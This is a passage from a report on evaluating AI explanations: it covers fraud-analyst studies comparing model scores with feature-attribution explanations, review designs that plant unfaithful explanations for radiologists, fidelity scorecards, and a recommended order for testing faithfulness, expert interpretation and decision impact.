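Researchers can also judge an explanation by whether people make better decisions with it, but they have to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. One study of anaesthetists found that an AI system with explanations helped them anticipate low blood oxygen during surgery. However, the study compared the whole system with no AI, so the prediction alone might have helped just as much.

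*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) separated the effect of an explanation from that of the model's score in a study of online shopping fraud. Three professional analysts reviewed real transactions that were hard for a retailer's fraud model to classify. They first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's risk score, and finally the data and score with an explanation. Each explanation listed the six factors that contributed most to the score, according to one of three feature attribution methods (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter).

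Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), including several of the same researchers, repeated the study in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They used the same analysts, retailer and attribution methods but a more realistic design. They also added two sets of dummy explanations, one listing factors chosen at random and the other listing irrelevant factors, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

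| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per decision, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Seconds per decision, 2024 | Revenue lost, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
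| With random factors | | | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant factors | | | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the first study, analysts were most accurate without any AI. The score made them less accurate, and explanations seemed to reverse part of that loss. In the second, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, while explanations added no measurable benefit and two of the three explanation methods slowed them down significantly. Amarasinghe and colleagues call this a drastically different conclusion. Jesus and colleagues reported that the accuracy gain from adding explanations to the score, between 5.5 and 8.7 points, was not statistically significant, but Amarasinghe and colleagues describe it as significant. The two studies' results therefore differ less on explanations than on whether analysts need the AI at all.

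The share of fraud explains some of this. Jesus and colleagues chose transactions so that half were fraudulent, but only about 15% of the transactions that analysts really review are. Analysts approve most transactions, which lowers their accuracy much more when half are fraudulent than when few are. If the analysts in the first study had caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of honest customers at a 15% fraud rate, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations, so data only would no longer have come first.

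That doesn't explain why the score lowered accuracy in one study and raised it in the other. In the second study, the score would still have raised accuracy if half the transactions had been fraudulent. The difference may be due to chance, because the first study had only 200 transactions in each of these two conditions and its result was significant only at the 10% level (*p* = 0.08).

At a 15% fraud rate, an analyst who approved every order would be 85% accurate, better than any result in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore changed the measure of success to the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through wrong decisions. On their assumptions, approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300, including penalties and the further fraud it attracts, while blocking an honest $100 order costs $80. (The paper gives the weight for missed fraud as −3, but its formula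 makes sense only with +3.) If all orders were the same size, approving everything would lose about 13% of possible revenue, which is worse than any result in the table. The score improved accuracy by reducing the number of honest customers blocked, but it hardly changed the share of frauds caught, so the loss of revenue hardly changed either.

The second study also let analysts pass a doubtful transaction to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers counted each referral as a correct decision that took ten extra minutes. Analysts referred 5.9% of transactions with data only and 2.2% with the score. This difference accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score appeared to save.

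Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that explanations helped, but their study could have missed a moderate effect. Each condition had 500 transactions, of which only about 75 were frauds. The analysts caught about 37 of these with the score alone and about 30 with each explanation method. This drop would be worrying if real, but it could easily be due to chance. Every analyst also went through the conditions in the same order, so practice may have affected the results.

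Revenue losses were about the same with dummy explanations as with real ones, so the content of the real explanations apparently made little difference to the analysts' decisions. The analysts did notice that something was wrong with the dummies, because they rated the information much lower than when they had the data alone. With real explanations, they felt more confident than with the score but did no better.

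Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, report a similar mismatch in a document-matching task that stood in for choosing peer reviewers. Most participants who saw explanations from popular methods thought they were helpful, but their decisions were significantly worse than with the model's score alone. Highlighting phrases that appeared in both documents did improve decisions, even though those highlights don't explain the model.

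### Reviews that can fail a bad explanation

The fraud analysts' low ratings suggest that professionals can reject some bad explanations if a study includes them. But an explanation based on the last two digits of an internet address is easy to reject, and the analysts saw the dummy explanations in separate blocks. A harder review would mix convincing but unfaithful explanations with real ones.

The review would start with each radiologist recording her own diagnosis and marking the region she relied on before she sees the AI's answer, because Xu and colleagues found some evidence that seeing it first makes people defer to it. The organisers would not tell her which method produced each explanation. They would present all the explanations in the same format, as Jesus and colleagues did, so that she couldn't guess the method from the colours or layout.

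The planted explanations take the most work because somebody has to know they are unfaithful. An engineer could train a pneumonia model on films where the hospital's label predicts the disease, then cover the label to confirm that the model relies on it. The engineer could then pair the model's answers with heat maps that highlight the lung lobe. For a language model, the engineer could add a hint that changes the answer and keep the explanations that don't mention it. Lago and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which deliberately incorrect computer marks on medical images made readers perform worse.

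The form should include a question about whether the explanation describes what the model relied on, with "can't tell" as a possible answer. That will often be the right answer for a map of the lobe, and leaving it out would push reviewers to approve maps they can't judge.

Suppose the reviewers judge 40 planted explanations and approve 12. The estimated false-approval rate is 12/40, or 30%. With *p* = 0.3, *n* = 40 and *z* = 1.96, a standard formula gives the 95% interval:

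[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*) ≈ 0.18 to 0.45.

The true rate could therefore plausibly be between about 18% and 45%. If the same reviewers approve 90% of faithful explanations, and half of all explanations are faithful, the diagnostic-test formula from the start of the report gives a 75% chance that an approved explanation is faithful. That chance would be 83% if the true rate were 18%, and 67% if it were 45%.

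These figures assume that the 40 judgements are independent. If four radiologists each judge the same ten explanations, they will tend to be misled by the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between their judgements of the same explanation, the 40 judgements carry about as much information as 16 independent ones (40 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5)), and the interval widens to about 13% to 54%. It is better to plant 40 different explanations and give each to one radiologist. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side would take more than 300 such explanations.

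The measured rate may also overstate how well reviewers detect unfaithful explanations in routine work. Reviewers who know that a test includes planted explanations will look harder than usual, and real faults may be less obvious than the ones the engineer planted. But if reviewers approve planted explanations nearly as often as faithful ones even under these conditions, the hospital has learned that their approval is very weak evidence of faithfulness.

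### Scoring plausibility and faithfulness separately

Developers also need to report faithfulness separately from approval. The framework Lago and colleagues published in January 2026 includes a scorecard with a separate entry for each test, so a high plausibility score can't hide a low fidelity score. Under the framework, developers should also describe who the explanation is for and when the method is known to fail.

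In their demonstration on 150 synthetic mammograms, they tested consistency by lowering the radiation dose or rotating the image. The heat maps could change noticeably while the detector's accuracy stayed stable. To test fidelity, they randomised parts of the model or hid the area that the map highlighted most. The detector became less accurate when they hid the area highlighted by Ablation CAM, but its accuracy hardly changed with Eigen CAM, which suggests that Eigen CAM's maps had highlighted areas the detector didn't need.

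One of the examples shows how easily a fidelity test can go wrong. When the researchers hid the highlighted area, the prediction stayed the same but the map changed a lot, and they count this as a sign of higher fidelity. This is weak evidence that the original map was faithful, because the hidden area wasn't necessary for the prediction. The changed map shows only that the mapping method responds to the image.

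The order of the tests is also a problem. Lago and colleagues check plausibility before fidelity because, they argue, an implausible explanation may offer little insight even if it reflects the model well. If a developer set a pass mark for plausibility, a map that accurately showed a model relying on a hospital's label would fail before anyone tested its fidelity. Testing fidelity first would avoid this.

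### Asking physicians what changed

In an audit of medical image classifiers, DeGrave and colleagues generated images that changed a classifier's output and had physicians interpret the differences. This is a better use of physicians' knowledge than asking them whether a heat map looks right. The team's earlier COVID-19 study had already used image-generating networks as well as saliency maps to find out what the classifiers in that study relied on, according to the trade magazine CLP.

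In the pneumonia example, a generator would alter a film slightly until the model's answer switched from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia". The radiologist would then compare the two films. She might report that the opacity had faded, or that it was still there but the label in the corner had gone. She wouldn't have to guess what the model used, because the researchers would already have measured that these changes, taken together, altered its answer. She would identify the changes and judge whether they have anything to do with pneumonia, as her training prepared her to do.

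This method has limits too. A generator may change several things at once, such as the opacity and the contrast of the film, so the radiologist can't tell which of them mattered. An engineer can deal with this by making each change separately and rerunning the model. The radiologist also can't describe a change she can't see, and the networks that predicted patients' race show that a model can rely on features radiologists can't see.

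### An order of work

A hospital or developer that wants to combine these methods should test faithfulness first, then ask specialists what the explanations imply, and then find out whether the explanations improve decisions. This order resembles Chen and Talwalkar's advice to start with cheap tests and reserve expensive studies with real users for the methods that pass.

Testing faithfulness mostly takes computing time and an engineer's work. Hiding 5% of a film at a time takes about 20 runs, so 200 films need 4,000 runs for each mapping method, which is not much for an image classifier. A language model needs far more because each question has to be repeated. A hospital that has bought a closed system may be unable to run some of these tests and should then ask the vendor for the results. An explanation that passes may still be unfaithful, since perturbation tests can miss overlapping reasons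 and be skewed by unnatural edits. If an explanation fails, doctors shouldn't see it as an account of the model, although good performance may still justify using the model.

Specialists then answer "If the model relies on this, where will it go wrong?" instead of "Does this look right?" A radiologist who learns that a model relies on the word "portable" can predict that it will miss pneumonia in patients who are well enough to walk. Three radiologists who each spend three minutes on each of 100 explanations need 15 hours in total, and planted explanations add to that time. The specialists' answers are still limited by gaps and mistakes in medical knowledge.

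Decision studies take the most work. Amarasinghe and colleagues needed 3,500 decisions to compare seven conditions, and the analysts who made them had to take time away from their normal work. Chen and Talwalkar suggest screening explanations first with a simulated user, a second model that receives the same information as the analyst and tries to predict the right answer. If an explanation doesn't improve the second model's predictions, it may not be worth testing on people. Chen and Talwalkar don't think a simulation can replace a study with real users, though.

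When the study goes ahead, both groups should see the same predictions, but only one should see the explanations, as Stan and colleagues recommend. The researchers should count how often people accept wrong advice as well as how often they are right overall. The result applies to the users, cases and model in the study, and a software update could change it. If faithful explanations don't improve decisions, the hospital can leave them off doctors' screens and let developers keep using them to check whether the model relies on shortcuts.
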